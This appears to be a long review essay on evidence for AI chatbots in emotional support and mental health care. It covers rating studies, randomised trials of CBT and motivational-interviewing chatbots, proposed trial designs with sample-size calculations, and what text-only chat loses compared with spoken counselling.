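Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) come closer to measuring whether replies help in *Empathy on Demand*, a study of online harassment. They asked 431 people to imagine receiving an abusive comment from a stranger on social media, ranging from "You're an idiot" to "You deserve to die." Each participant then read three replies, one from GPT-4o, one from a mental health professional and one from an ordinary person, and said how heard each reply made them feel and how much it helped them cope.

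GPT-4o did best on every measure. On scales from 1 to 7, participants' average rating for feeling heard was 5.43 after its replies, 4.15 after the professionals' and 4.39 after the laypeople's. For ability to cope, the averages were 5.45, 3.83 and 3.96. GPT-4o still did best after controlling for the length of the replies. Participants who felt more heard also felt more able to cope, and this accounted statistically for part of GPT-4o's advantage, especially with the severe comments. Results were similar among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment.

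Bergner and colleagues read this as evidence that being heard restores a person's confidence to act. If they are right, warmth is part of what makes a reply helpful. But participants rated both at the same time for the same short reply, so a general liking for the reply could have raised both ratings. The coping scale also measured whether the reply helped the person make a plan. Language models offered an average of 5.6 coping strategies per reply, compared with 1.3 from people, and a reply with more suggestions would naturally score higher on that scale.

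The models favoured active responses, such as reporting or confronting the harasser and seeking support, whereas ordinary people mostly recommended ignoring or blocking them. Bergner and colleagues treat the active responses as a strength. But blocking may be wiser when an anonymous stranger has written "You're an idiot", and a rating of how able someone feels to cope doesn't show which advice would have turned out better.

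The study also challenges Hill's ordering, which puts exploration before action. The models offered several suggestions at once without asking anything about the person, and people still felt more heard. But the design made exploration almost impossible, because the situation was imaginary, the participants had nothing more to tell, and nobody could reply. The professionals, who would normally begin with questions, had to write one message to a patient they knew nothing about. The result is much more relevant to someone who wants quick advice about a clear-cut event than to someone who can't yet say what is wrong.

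### The case for warmth

There is a serious argument that the distinction between warmth and help is overdrawn. A distressed person who seeks support may need above all to be understood by someone, in which case being understood is much of the help. On this view, people who prefer the warmer reply are reporting a benefit.

Research on human therapists suggests that feeling understood may help clients even when the therapist's understanding is imperfect. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and confirmed a moderate link between therapist empathy and outcome. Ratings of how empathetic the therapist seemed predicted outcomes better than tests of how accurately the therapist had read the client. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses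 in which the patient's own impression predicted success better than a therapist's or an observer's.

A similar pattern appears in cancer care. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients' ratings of their doctor's empathy were associated with the patients' anxiety, satisfaction and emotional well-being after the consultation. The doctors' ratings of their own empathy were associated with none of these and barely correlated with the patients' ratings. On average, patients rated their doctors' empathy higher than the doctors did.

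These findings are a good reason to ask the person who received the support, but they give much less reason to trust the ratings in most chatbot studies. The raters in *HEART* and in Chi and colleagues' study judged replies to other people, and Bergner and colleagues' participants imagined themselves as recipients. Liu and colleagues' 2021 test is the only one of these studies in which people evaluated support they had just received from a chatbot in conversation, and its models are long out of date.

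The therapy studies also can't establish the direction of cause and effect. Clients who are recovering may think better of their therapists, and a patient who arrives calm may find the doctor kinder. A client who feels understood also usually believes that a person has made the effort to understand. *AI can help people feel heard* reports that people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from an AI. This suggests that some of the value lies in that belief, which a chatbot can't honestly supply.

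Even if feeling understood does help, it isn't enough to show which reply is more helpful. The woman with the silent friends may feel most understood by the reply that agrees they have dropped her. That comfort might give her the confidence to ring one of them, or it might confirm her decision never to contact them again, in which case she would lose a friend who drove her to hospital. She would rate the reply highly that evening in either case, so only what happens afterwards can show whether it helped. Trials that follow people's symptoms can detect some of this.

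A developer could make the comparison fairer by holding warmth constant. Two versions of the same strong model would get the same instructions to be kind, but only one would also get the skills. People with a current problem would talk to one version, then answer questions about themselves, such as whether they now see the situation differently and what they intend to do. A week later, the developer could repeat the questions and ask what they did. Trained raters could also score the conversations for endorsement. If the version with the skills did no better on any of these measures, the developer could drop the skills and keep the instructions to be kind.

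## Whether people get better

Researchers use randomised trials to find out whether a chatbot helps, because a person may rate its replies highly and feel no better a month later. They assign people by chance to the chatbot or to a comparison group, and give everyone the same questionnaire before and after. For depression, the usual questionnaire is the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about the past two weeks and is scored from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning more symptoms. Researchers have now run several trials of chatbots built on large language models. Most of these chatbots used cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on habits of thought and behaviour. None of the trials below tested Hill's helping skills, so the evidence on her model is indirect.

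### Therabot

The best-known trial, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *NEJM AI*, 2025), used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with marked symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot, a chatbot fine-tuned on expert dialogues in the style of CBT, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four without prompts. On average, they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours in conversation.

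National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, reports that after four weeks PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks the falls were 7.93 and 4.22. Therabot's advantage was about 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight. For anxiety, its advantage at four weeks was 0.84 standard deviations, a large effect, but the trial was small enough that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.38 to 1.30.

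The figures people usually quote are larger. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions of 51 per cent in depressive symptoms, 31 per cent in anxiety and 19 per cent in eating-disorder concerns. These are reductions within the Therabot group, without subtracting the change in the waiting group. On the PHQ-9, the waiting group, which had no chatbot, improved 43 per cent as much as the Therabot group over four weeks and 53 per cent as much over eight.

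Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and about 27 per cent were already receiving other treatment. People who answer an advertisement for an AI therapist are also likely to be open to one. Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them, corrected 13 and stepped in 15 times over safety, so the trial tested a supervised chatbot. Heinz and colleagues want the next trial to have an active control, meaning a comparison group that gets something to do.

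### Trials with an active control

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 540 American adults who had raised anxiety or depression scores. For six weeks, 322 of them had access to Limbic Care, a generative CBT app, and 218 had a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises as plain text and images. App users opened their material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but their anxiety and depression improved no more than the workbook group's.

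This null result deserves weight because the researchers had planned for enough participants to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect they expected, they had predicted that the app would do better, and some of them work for the company that makes it. In the app's "Let's Chat" feature, which had no equivalent in the workbook, the chatbot listened and responded with empathy in the tradition of Carl Rogers, from which Hill also took her exploration stage. Any benefit from that listening didn't show up in symptoms over six weeks, though participants could ignore the feature, and the app differed from the workbook in other ways.

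Participants who chose the app's structured "guided sessions" reported a larger fall in anxiety, but people who choose such sessions may have been more likely to improve anyway.

The same problem affects a much-quoted figure from the same company. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports two studies. In the controlled one, 227 people each had a live session with a general model, with the same model plus Limbic's clinical layer (software that reads the conversation and steers the model towards CBT), or with a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians, who didn't know who or what had conducted each session, scored the transcripts for competence in CBT. Models with the layer scored 43 per cent higher than models without it, and also scored higher than the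 therapists.

Holding the model constant is the right way to find out what a framework adds, and few studies do it. However, the clinicians scored fidelity to CBT. Participants' ratings of the layered models did not differ significantly from their ratings of human therapists.

The claim about recovery comes from the second study, which followed 8,920 people who used the company's app in ordinary life. Of those with the most exposure to the clinical layer, 52 per cent recovered over about ten weeks, against 33 per cent of those with less. The study didn't assign exposure, and the layer is used mostly in structured sessions, so the high-exposure group consists largely of people who kept doing structured therapy. When McFadyen and colleagues had a computer assign people to the app or a workbook, the app users did no better. That comparison is different because the workbook is also a treatment,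 but the 19-point gap is still not a reliable estimate of the layer's effect.

### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) is the trial that comes closest to isolating a counselling method, though it is small. It compared ChatMind, an app that follows solution-focused therapy, with ordinary ChatGPT and with no intervention. Solution-focused therapy moves quickly from the person's problem to a small step they could take, so it is nearer to Hill's action stage than to exploration. For three weeks, 44 people were to complete three ChatMind sessions a week, 60 were to talk to ChatGPT equally often about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in the questionnaires.

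The differences in the table are measured in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean a greater fall in symptoms. The last row covers well-being, so positive numbers there mean a greater rise.

| Outcome after three weeks | ChatMind vs nothing | ChatGPT vs nothing | ChatMind vs ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.47 | −0.44 | −0.03 |
| Depression severity and impairment | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
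| Anxiety | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Well-being | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.07 |

Only the first two numbers in the top row are statistically significant. ChatGPT produced nearly all of the effect on depression, with no therapeutic method beyond what it had learned in ordinary training.

Kuta and colleagues call their findings preliminary because the sample was small, and the confidence interval for the top-right figure runs from −0.46 to 0.39. But in PHQ-9 points, that interval runs from 2.6 in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's, and both are below the 3.3 or so that the researchers cite as the smallest difference that matters clinically. So the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the method, but it gives little support to a large one.

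Several limitations weaken even that reading. Only about 63 per cent of participants answered the final questionnaire. In the ChatGPT group, 62 per cent completed every session, compared with 39 per cent in the ChatMind group, which required a promotional code. The two apps differed in design as well as method. Some participants joined through another app from ChatMind's parent company.

### Larger samples and longer follow-up

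Three weeks is too short to tell much about whether a benefit lasts. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term effects on depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks, so their long-term effects are unknown.

Two trials that followed people for longer had different results. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) studied 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress. Access to an AI-powered app improved their mental health by 0.3 standard deviations over six months, and they slept better and missed less work. It also made them more likely to seek traditional help, so some of the gain may have come from that help. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil,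 2026) found that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers over a year. Both trials tested the effect of access, and some participants may have seldom used the app they were given.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people reframe their beliefs about a separation, and the effect of a single conversation was still detectable a month later. Among the 173 people who answered after a month, distress scores had fallen by 9.84 points with the chatbot and 7.26 in the control group, an advantage of 0.26 standard deviations. The advantage was smaller than at seven days, and the one-month analysis was exploratory. The control group's fall was about three quarters as large as the chatbot group's, so much of the distress after a breakup seems to ease without help. Reframing belongs to Hill's insight stage,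 which the ESConv labels leave out, and the result is still a reason to reconsider that omission.

Loneliness can also fall without help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a well-being app at several institutions. Students in both groups became less lonely over the semester, but loneliness fell faster among those with the app. The app seemed to work more by raising positive feelings such as calm than by reducing negative ones, so measuring only depression would have missed much of the effect.

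Pooled results suggest a moderate effect on depression and little effect on anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a difference of −0.40 across ten studies of depression and −0.03 across eight studies of anxiety. The anxiety result is far smaller than Therabot's 0.84. Among adolescents and young adults, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found a difference of −0.43 for depression across all kinds of chatbot. The estimated effect for generative chatbots alone was large but not statistically significant.

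### Motivational interviewing chatbots

Most tests of MI chatbots have ended before anyone's behaviour could change. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Aimi, a chatbot that uses the open model Llama 3.3 70B to process each message in several steps. One step checks whether the conversation has met the goals of its current phase (engaging, focusing, evoking or planning) and can move on. The next picks a technique that suits the phase, and the last writes the reply.

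Another step checks whether the person has gone off topic. If someone in a session about exercise brings up stress at work, Aimi acknowledges it and steers the conversation back to exercise. That is reasonable in a health coach, but in an emotional-support chatbot the stress would be the topic, so a developer can't reuse the design without changes.

Eighteen adults in Singapore chatted for about 20 minutes each with Aimi, with a human coach, and with a scripted bot that offered fixed answers to choose from. The coach had taken a ten-hour online course and a two-day refresher. An MI expert coded the transcripts. The table shows medians, with change talk as a share of what the clients said for or against changing.

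| Measure | Aimi | Novice coach | Scripted bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Complex reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Change talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |

The participants were role-playing, which weakens the change-talk row, even though that row seems the most important because it concerns the client. Shenoi and colleagues asked them to play someone inactive, but 12 of the 18 already met the guidelines for physical activity. An actor with no real reluctance to exercise can easily produce change talk. The participants' own ratings of empathy, alliance and motivation to change did not differ significantly between the three coaches, and some people found Aimi too long-winded and thought it reflected too often. With one expert coding and 18 participants, the study shows that Aimi can conduct recognisable MI about as well as a beginner.

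The alcohol studies have the same limit. Steenstra, Nouraei and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Agents for Alcohol Use Counseling*, gave GPT-4 an MI prompt and the animated body of a counsellor called Dr. Anderson. In one study, 40 laypeople rated replies at 12 points in real transcripts for sense, safety and empathy, giving the chatbot 5.52 out of 7 and human counsellors 4.41. In the last study, MI experts played the clients. The prompt told the chatbot to help each client find a definite step they could take within the next week towards drinking less. The researchers could have tested this by recruiting people who wanted to drink less and asking them a week later whether they had taken the step, but nobody in these studies had a drinking problem.

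Karve and colleagues' 2025 review covers 15 studies of AI systems that deliver MI. Thirteen reported good feasibility or acceptability, but only six formally assessed whether the system followed MI. For the other nine, it is unclear whether good or bad results had anything to do with MI. Three of the 15 studies reported significant changes in behaviour, and three were randomised trials. Nine of the systems were scripted and only four used large language models, so much of this evidence concerns a technology that developers have since moved away from.

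All three randomised trials recruited smokers. Two of them, with 287 and 233 participants, compared an MI chatbot with a confrontational one. The MI chatbot could do better merely by being polite, and hardly any developer would build a confrontational one. He and colleagues' 2022 trial made a better comparison, between an MI chatbot and a neutral one, with 172 daily smokers. But its outcomes were engagement, alliance with the chatbot, perceived empathy and intention to quit, and smokers who intend to quit may keep smoking.

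A pilot of the chatbot Woebot tracked cravings in 101 adults with problematic substance use. It had no comparison group, so it can't show how much cravings would have eased without the chatbot.

### What a waiting list can't separate

A woman who joins a trial like Therabot's during the worst month of her year would probably improve somewhat by the next month anyway. The waiting list accounts for this, because the people on it are also past their worst month. But she also expects the chatbot to help, and her phone reminds her to put her day into words each evening. The chatbot replies at once, at any hour, with the general good sense that a large language model has even without counselling training. It also uses the counselling skills on which its developer trained it. People on the waiting list get none of this, and knowing that may discourage them. A difference of 3.5 points combines all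 these influences, and the trial cannot separate them.

Some evidence suggests that the skills account for the smaller part of any improvement. The most direct is ChatGPT's result in Kuta and colleagues' trial. Less direct evidence comes from the first trial of a mental health chatbot, in which students used Woebot, a scripted CBT program, for two weeks. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that Woebot reduced depression by about 0.44 standard deviations more than written information did. GPT-4o, with no therapeutic method, had almost exactly the same advantage over no intervention. If a script with a method and a modern model without one work equally well, the cause may well be something they share, such as regularly writing about one's troubles and getting an answer. The populations and comparison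 groups differed, though, so the match could be a coincidence.

Different comparisons can rule out different explanations for why people improve. To control for regular use and attention, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to the companion chatbot Replika with a control group that played daily word games, and invited everyone to a follow-up survey four weeks after the final interview. To keep the model constant, *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (Zeng and Nakano, 2025) used GPT-4o for every MI method it compared, with 192 participants. But all of its chatbots used MI, and it measured adherence to MI and the quality of listening, so it can't show whether MI itself helps people get better.

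*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) has the most useful design because it separates the effect of counselling from that of the language model's rewording. In a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, one group got fixed template messages, another got the same messages reworded by a language model, and a third got the reworded messages plus counselling. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the counselling. But each group had only 26 to 28 people, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is larger than almost any plausible effect of counselling skills alone.

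### A trial that would isolate the skills

Developers could run a full trial comparing two equally kind versions of one model, only one of which has the skills, with both groups getting the same app, reminders and safety rules. A third group could use a version with equally long extra instructions about something other than counselling, such as tone and layout, because a longer prompt may change a model's replies whatever it contains.

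Unlike a waiting list, this design makes blinding possible. Participants would know they had a support chatbot but not which version, and the interviewers assessing them by telephone wouldn't know the version either. The interviewers would use a symptom scale and ask about functioning, such as days of work missed, sleep, and whether the person had seen friends. They would assess participants after four weeks of use and again three and six months later.

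The researchers would also have to check that the versions behaved differently. A strong model may reflect and ask open questions without being told to, and if trained coders can't tell the two sets of transcripts apart, a null result would not show whether the skills help. The researchers would need to use the same model version throughout the trial, since hosted models change. They should analyse everyone they randomised, including people who dropped out, because a framework that drives people away is worse for those people than one that keeps them talking.

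How many people this takes depends on the size of the difference, $d$, in standard deviations. For a standard test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the number in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent level and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. With $d = 0.2$, which counts as small, $n$ is 392. The table shows other values. It converts them into PHQ-9 points using the spread of scores in Kuta and colleagues' trial, about 5.7 points, and assumes that a third of participants drop out, slightly fewer than in that trial.

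| Difference | PHQ-9 points | People per group | People to recruit for two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 63 | 190 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 175 | 526 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 392 | 1,176 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1,568 | 4,704 |

Taking each person's starting score into account reduces these numbers. If scores before and after correlate at 0.6, the 392 falls to about 251.

A difference of 1.1 points is only a third of what clinicians regard as meaningful, but it is worth looking for because a prompt costs almost nothing to add and a small average can hide a large gain for a few people. A trial that found no difference would also be useful. With 392 people answering in each group, the margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations, so a null result would rule out all but a trivial difference, and developers could stop paying for labels and fine-tuning as a way to help people recover. A trial of this size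 is feasible, since Angelucci and colleagues enrolled 1,964 women.

A trial of an MI chatbot should recruit people who are ambivalent about changing a particular habit, and measure whether the habit changes. If the habit is smoking, a breath test for carbon monoxide can check what participants report. If 10 per cent of smokers quit after talking to a neutral chatbot and 15 per cent after talking to one that uses MI, a trial needs about 690 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, whereas the study by He and colleagues had 172 in total.

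## What is lost when the conversation is only text

Hill's helping skills and MI both come from spoken sessions, in which the counsellor hears the client's voice, sees their face and can choose when to speak. Most support chatbots exchange written messages. Some skills, such as asking open questions, still work well in text. Others rely on cues that text lacks, so a chatbot that copies the counsellor's words reproduces only part of the skill.

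### Silence

In ordinary conversation, silences rarely last longer than about a second. Therapists allow much longer ones, and *Silence after narratives by patients in psychodynamic psychotherapy* examines only those over three seconds. It also cites two cases of couples' therapy in which therapists got a client to say more by staying quiet. According to *How Speakers Orient to the Notable Absence of Talk*, a well-judged silence lets clients reflect and connect with their feelings while the therapist watches them and decides how to respond.

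A chatbot that answers as soon as the person presses send leaves no pause. Making it wait wouldn't help much, because a ten-second delay in a chat window looks like a bad connection. In *PAL* (2025), palliative care trainees practised on simulated patients by typing and by speaking. Most preferred speaking because it was more realistic, and one complained that in the typed version "You weren't leaving any silences or any pauses."

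In text, the closest substitute for a therapist's silence is a short message without a question, such as "That sounds like a hard day to remember. There's no hurry to answer." A developer can also have the chatbot wait to reply while the person is still sending messages. Both give the person time, but neither reproduces a shared silence, in which the client can see that the therapist is still paying attention.

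Writing also removes the pressure to fill a silence. LaForge, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, interviewed 39 young adults in Oregon who had had suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used a crisis text service. One described texting as a buffer, because a listener on the phone may take a pause as a sign that something is wrong. Another found phone calls stressful because he had to answer on the spot.

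### Tone in a reflection

A counsellor could say "You keep cancelling" to the bereaved person from the first example as a gentle observation, a sharp reproach or, with a rising voice, a question. *Empathy, Challenge, and Psychophysiological Activation in Therapist–Client Interaction* notes that therapists convey both empathy and challenge partly through facial expression and prosody (the pitch, pace and loudness of speech). On a screen, the reader has to imagine the tone, and someone who already feels guilty about their friends may imagine a harsh one.

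Smileys only partly make up for what is lost in text. *Techniques for Improving Communication of Emotional Content in Text-Only Web-Based Therapeutic Communications* (Paul, Cox and colleagues, 2017) screened 5,731 publications for experiments on smileys, trailing dots, feelings described in brackets and similar devices, and found six, all on smileys or emoticons. Smileys and emoticons affected how readers interpreted a message, but in one study a smiley did not soften a message with negative wording. None of the six experiments measured the working relationship, satisfaction or distress.

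In text, a chatbot can use wording to mark a reflection as a guess, much as a rising voice would in speech. For example, "I may have this wrong, but does going out feel like leaving her behind?" invites a correction. However, a chatbot that hedges every reflection soon sounds formulaic, and language models already overuse stock openings such as "It sounds like you're feeling".

Specific detail works better than hedging. In speech, a counsellor can repeat three of the client's words and show understanding through their voice. A written reflection has to show understanding through its content, so simple reflections probably lose more in writing than complex ones do. The experiments Paul and colleagues found don't test this, but a developer could do so by having people read and listen to the same reflections.

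### Tears and hesitation

People seldom show emotion through words alone. *Emotion Talk in Psychotherapy* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 close studies of therapy recordings, describes how clients also use their faces and posture. An expression can last after a sentence ends and show that the feeling has not passed.

Therapists miss some signs of distress even on video, which conveys more than the text a chatbot receives. In *Experiences of Remote Provision across a Voluntary Sector Organisation*, a member of staff describes young people who say on screen that everything is great while their hands, out of sight, could be fidgeting or scratching. One person who had remote sessions said the worker "couldn't tell when I was upset".

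The obvious substitute for seeing or hearing a person is to ask how they feel. Therapists who moved their work online had to ask about feelings more directly, and *The transition to Teletherapy* cites advice to ask questions that seem "overly obvious". *Online Group Psychotherapy*, a review of group therapy over video, adds that therapists can encourage clients to describe bodily sensations. A chatbot could ask, "What's it like to be writing this down?" The person can also type "I'm crying", as De Coninck and Emmers (2023) point out in *Online, the counselor can't see me cry*.

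But asking reveals only what the person notices and chooses to tell. LaForge and colleagues found that some young adults edited their messages to control how much they disclosed about suicidal thoughts, so that they could get support without involving the police or emergency services. A counsellor in the room might have noticed signs of what they left out.

An app could record how long a person took to reply or how much they deleted, but these are poor substitutes for seeing their face. Someone who takes four minutes to reply may have been crying or answering the door, and someone who deletes a sentence has decided not to send it.

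Baldo and colleagues found that models already ask too many questions, so a chatbot should probably save this one for moments when distress is likely, such as after someone first mentions a death or when long messages suddenly become short.

### How a challenge landed

A counsellor who points out a discrepancy can see within a second or two whether the client is considering it or feels attacked, and can soften the point before the client says anything. Suppose a chatbot asks the woman with the silent friends how their silence fits with the drive to hospital on Sunday, and she writes, "I suppose." In person, her voice would probably show whether she was reconsidering or giving up on the conversation, but the written reply could mean either.

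A chatbot that can't see the client's reaction can ask about it. Baldo and colleagues' list of therapeutic moves includes process alignment, with the example "I think I moved too quickly there. How did that land for you?" The clinicians rarely made this move and the models seemed to make it even less often, though the figures are unreliable. A text chatbot should probably make it more often than the clinicians did, since clinicians can often see the answer without asking.

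Asking users how they felt about a challenge doesn't work if they have already left. A client who feels hurt in a session is usually still in the room when the therapist notices, but a chatbot user can close the app before seeing the question. Others will say the challenge was fine just to be polite. A text chatbot therefore needs to be more cautious about challenging people. It can ask whether the person is open to another way of looking at things, then raise one discrepancy in one short question. Some risk remains, which is a reason to challenge less often than a counsellor would face to face.

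### Spoken sessions as the yardstick

Developers often compare typed chatbots with transcripts of spoken sessions, and some train models on such transcripts. The comparison by Hu and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. The last column of the table divides the client's average words per turn by the combined average for both speakers.

| Source | Exchanges | Counsellor's words per turn | Client's words per turn | Client's share of the words |
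|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real MI sessions | 58 | 24 | 21 | 47% |
| Baichuan model | 18 | 49 | 15 | 23% |
| ChatGLM model | 17 | 52 | 11 | 18% |
| Llama model | 19 | 44 | 11 | 20% |

The models seem to do most of the talking, which is bad practice in MI. But Hu and colleagues warn that the table is not a simple comparison of humans and models. The real sessions were spoken in English and the researchers translated them into Chinese, while the models' conversations were typed in Chinese. The topics and sources also differed. Researchers played the clients in the typed conversations, and they may have had less to say than people who had the problem.

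Some of the gap is probably real. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), human listeners averaged about 15 words a turn and an AI chatbot about 57, so translation can't fully explain the long replies. Typing makes the imbalance worse because it takes effort for the client but not for the model, whereas two people typing to each other both have a reason to be brief.

The mismatch also affects what a model learns from transcripts and how researchers judge it. When the psychiatrist in Jha and colleagues' study said "Okay" to a man talking about his dying mother, the man could hear how she said it. A model trained to reproduce the transcript learns to type only "Okay", which could look dismissive in a chat.

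Baldo and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their comparison of moves. Their clinicians could respond to signals that the transcripts don't record, and the researchers think this may explain some of the differences they found. A clinician who heard a client's voice break may not have needed to ask how she felt, but a model reading only her words would need to. So some of the models' extra questions may be a sensible response to having less information.

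Typed conversations between people would be a fairer comparison. Shah and colleagues' messages from volunteers on 7 Cups are one source, though the volunteers had little training. Even skilled counsellors may not counsel as well by text as they do in speech. *Design and Methods of a Synchronous Online Motivational Interviewing Intervention* describes a weight-loss programme that delivers MI by live chat. Its five counsellors were clinical psychologists with experience of MI in person, but they still had to reach a set standard in practice chats before they could chat with participants.

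### When human counsellors type

Human therapists should do worse over text if it is a poor medium for counselling. The best test so far is a randomised trial of 850 American adults with depression, *Message-Based vs Video-Based Psychotherapy for Depression* (Pullmann, Rouvere and colleagues, 2025). Some exchanged written messages with a licensed therapist, who took between 15 minutes and 14 hours to reply, and the others met a therapist by video every week.

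After five weeks, average scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had fallen from about 14.4 to 9.2 with messages and 9.7 with video. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Among the people the researchers could assess, 28.9 per cent had responded to treatment by message and 27.7 per cent to treatment by video. If those they couldn't assess are counted as not having responded, the rates are 25 and 22 per cent. Fewer people dropped out of the message group (13 per cent) than the video group (21 per cent).

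The rates at twelve weeks were almost identical, at 47.5 and 47.2 per cent, but they are weaker evidence about text because participants who hadn't improved received both messages and video from the sixth week. Only the first five weeks give a clean comparison. The trial had no untreated group, and some of the researchers work for Talkspace, a company that sells online therapy.

There was some sign that messaging weakened the bond with the therapist. People who improved early rated this bond about equally whether they used messages or video. Among those who didn't, the message group's ratings at week four were about half a standard deviation lower. Video may help preserve the relationship when treatment isn't working. But these subgroups formed after the random assignment, so the people in them may have differed in other ways.

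Other research also suggests that a good working relationship can form in writing. *Responsible Relations* reviewed 28 text-based treatments and found that clients mostly rated the relationship highly. Most used email or delayed messages, as Pullmann and colleagues' therapists did, which gives a therapist time to think. Support chatbots usually work in live chat, where the evidence comes mainly from crisis services.

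*Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service* reports that people's messages contained less language about distress and suicide by the end of a conversation, after a small rise near the start. All nine studies of telephone lines in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* also found a fall in suicidal distress. People who make contact at their worst moment may calm down anyway, so these results can't show whether chat or telephone support helps more.

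MI has had a mixed record in chat. Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022), in *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, studied a Dutch service where some counsellors used MI and others used the service's usual five-phase method. Across 756 visitors, suicidal thoughts eased between the start and end of the chat. But counsellors at the service have used MI techniques consistently without drawing out enough change talk, according to *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing*. People learning MI face to face commonly have the same difficulty, so typing may not be the cause.

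Some disclosures are easier to make in writing. Several of the young adults LaForge and colleagues interviewed found suicidal thoughts easier to type than to say aloud. Some had texted from a bus or a lecture, and one from a home where speaking could have been dangerous. De Coninck and Emmers cite a survey in which members of online breast cancer communities said they expressed more emotion online than face to face.

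However, the same members felt less supported online, possibly because a reader who receives only words finds it harder to show that they have taken them in. De Coninck and Emmers found no study that tested whether the person reading a message recognises the emotion in it. The members were also fellow patients rather than counsellors, so a trained supporter might do better.

### Adding a voice

Many voice systems still lose the speaker's tone because they transcribe speech and pass only the words to the language model. *PRISM* (2026) presents a system that describes vocal cues in text, so the language model can reason about how the person sounded as well as what they said.

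Newer models take in sound directly. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) finds that these models represent a speaker's tone internally but make too little use of it. Giving them a transcript with a note such as "(with sadness)" raised accuracy close to perfect, with 0.98 and 0.91 for two models on one set of recordings. The note gives the answer away, so this result shows only that the models can use an emotion once someone has named it.

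Timing is harder still. Most systems wait for the person to finish before they respond, so they can't murmur "mm" while someone talks or stop when interrupted. *CounselPlex* (2026) introduces a counselling model that listens while it speaks. Speed matters as well. *HEART* puts the delay that disrupts a spoken exchange at 300 to 500 milliseconds. GPT-5, the top-ranked model on that benchmark, took about 700 milliseconds to begin a reply, and o3, in third place, took nearly 14 seconds. A typed conversation can absorb such a wait. (Hippocratic AI, which helped build the benchmark, reports about 400 milliseconds for its own model.)

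*Reading the Mood Behind Words* (2026), a virtual reality study, found the clearest gain from adding tone of voice. Thirty people spoke to an animated character that received either their words alone or their words plus the emotion that software had detected in their voice. They rated the conversation and their rapport with the character more highly when the emotion was included, and 28 of the 30 preferred that version. But the researchers had chosen sentences with neutral or ambiguous words for them to speak, which is where tone helps most. A typed message like "My mum died in the spring" leaves much less to infer. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone felt better afterwards.

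Studies that compare channels have found less difference between them. *Future You* (2025) had people interact with an AI version of their future self through text, voice or an animated avatar. Hope rose by 0.33 points in the text group and 0.37 in each of the other two. The groups did not differ significantly after adjustment for starting scores. Judging by the published statistics, the text and voice groups had only about 23 people each, so the study would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations.

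Adding a virtual body to a voice may not help. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), people rated voice-only agents slightly higher than those with a virtual body, at 7.5 against 7.05 out of 10 for trust and 8.15 against 7.2 for effectiveness. These are plain averages of ratings that varied widely, and the study did not test a text version.

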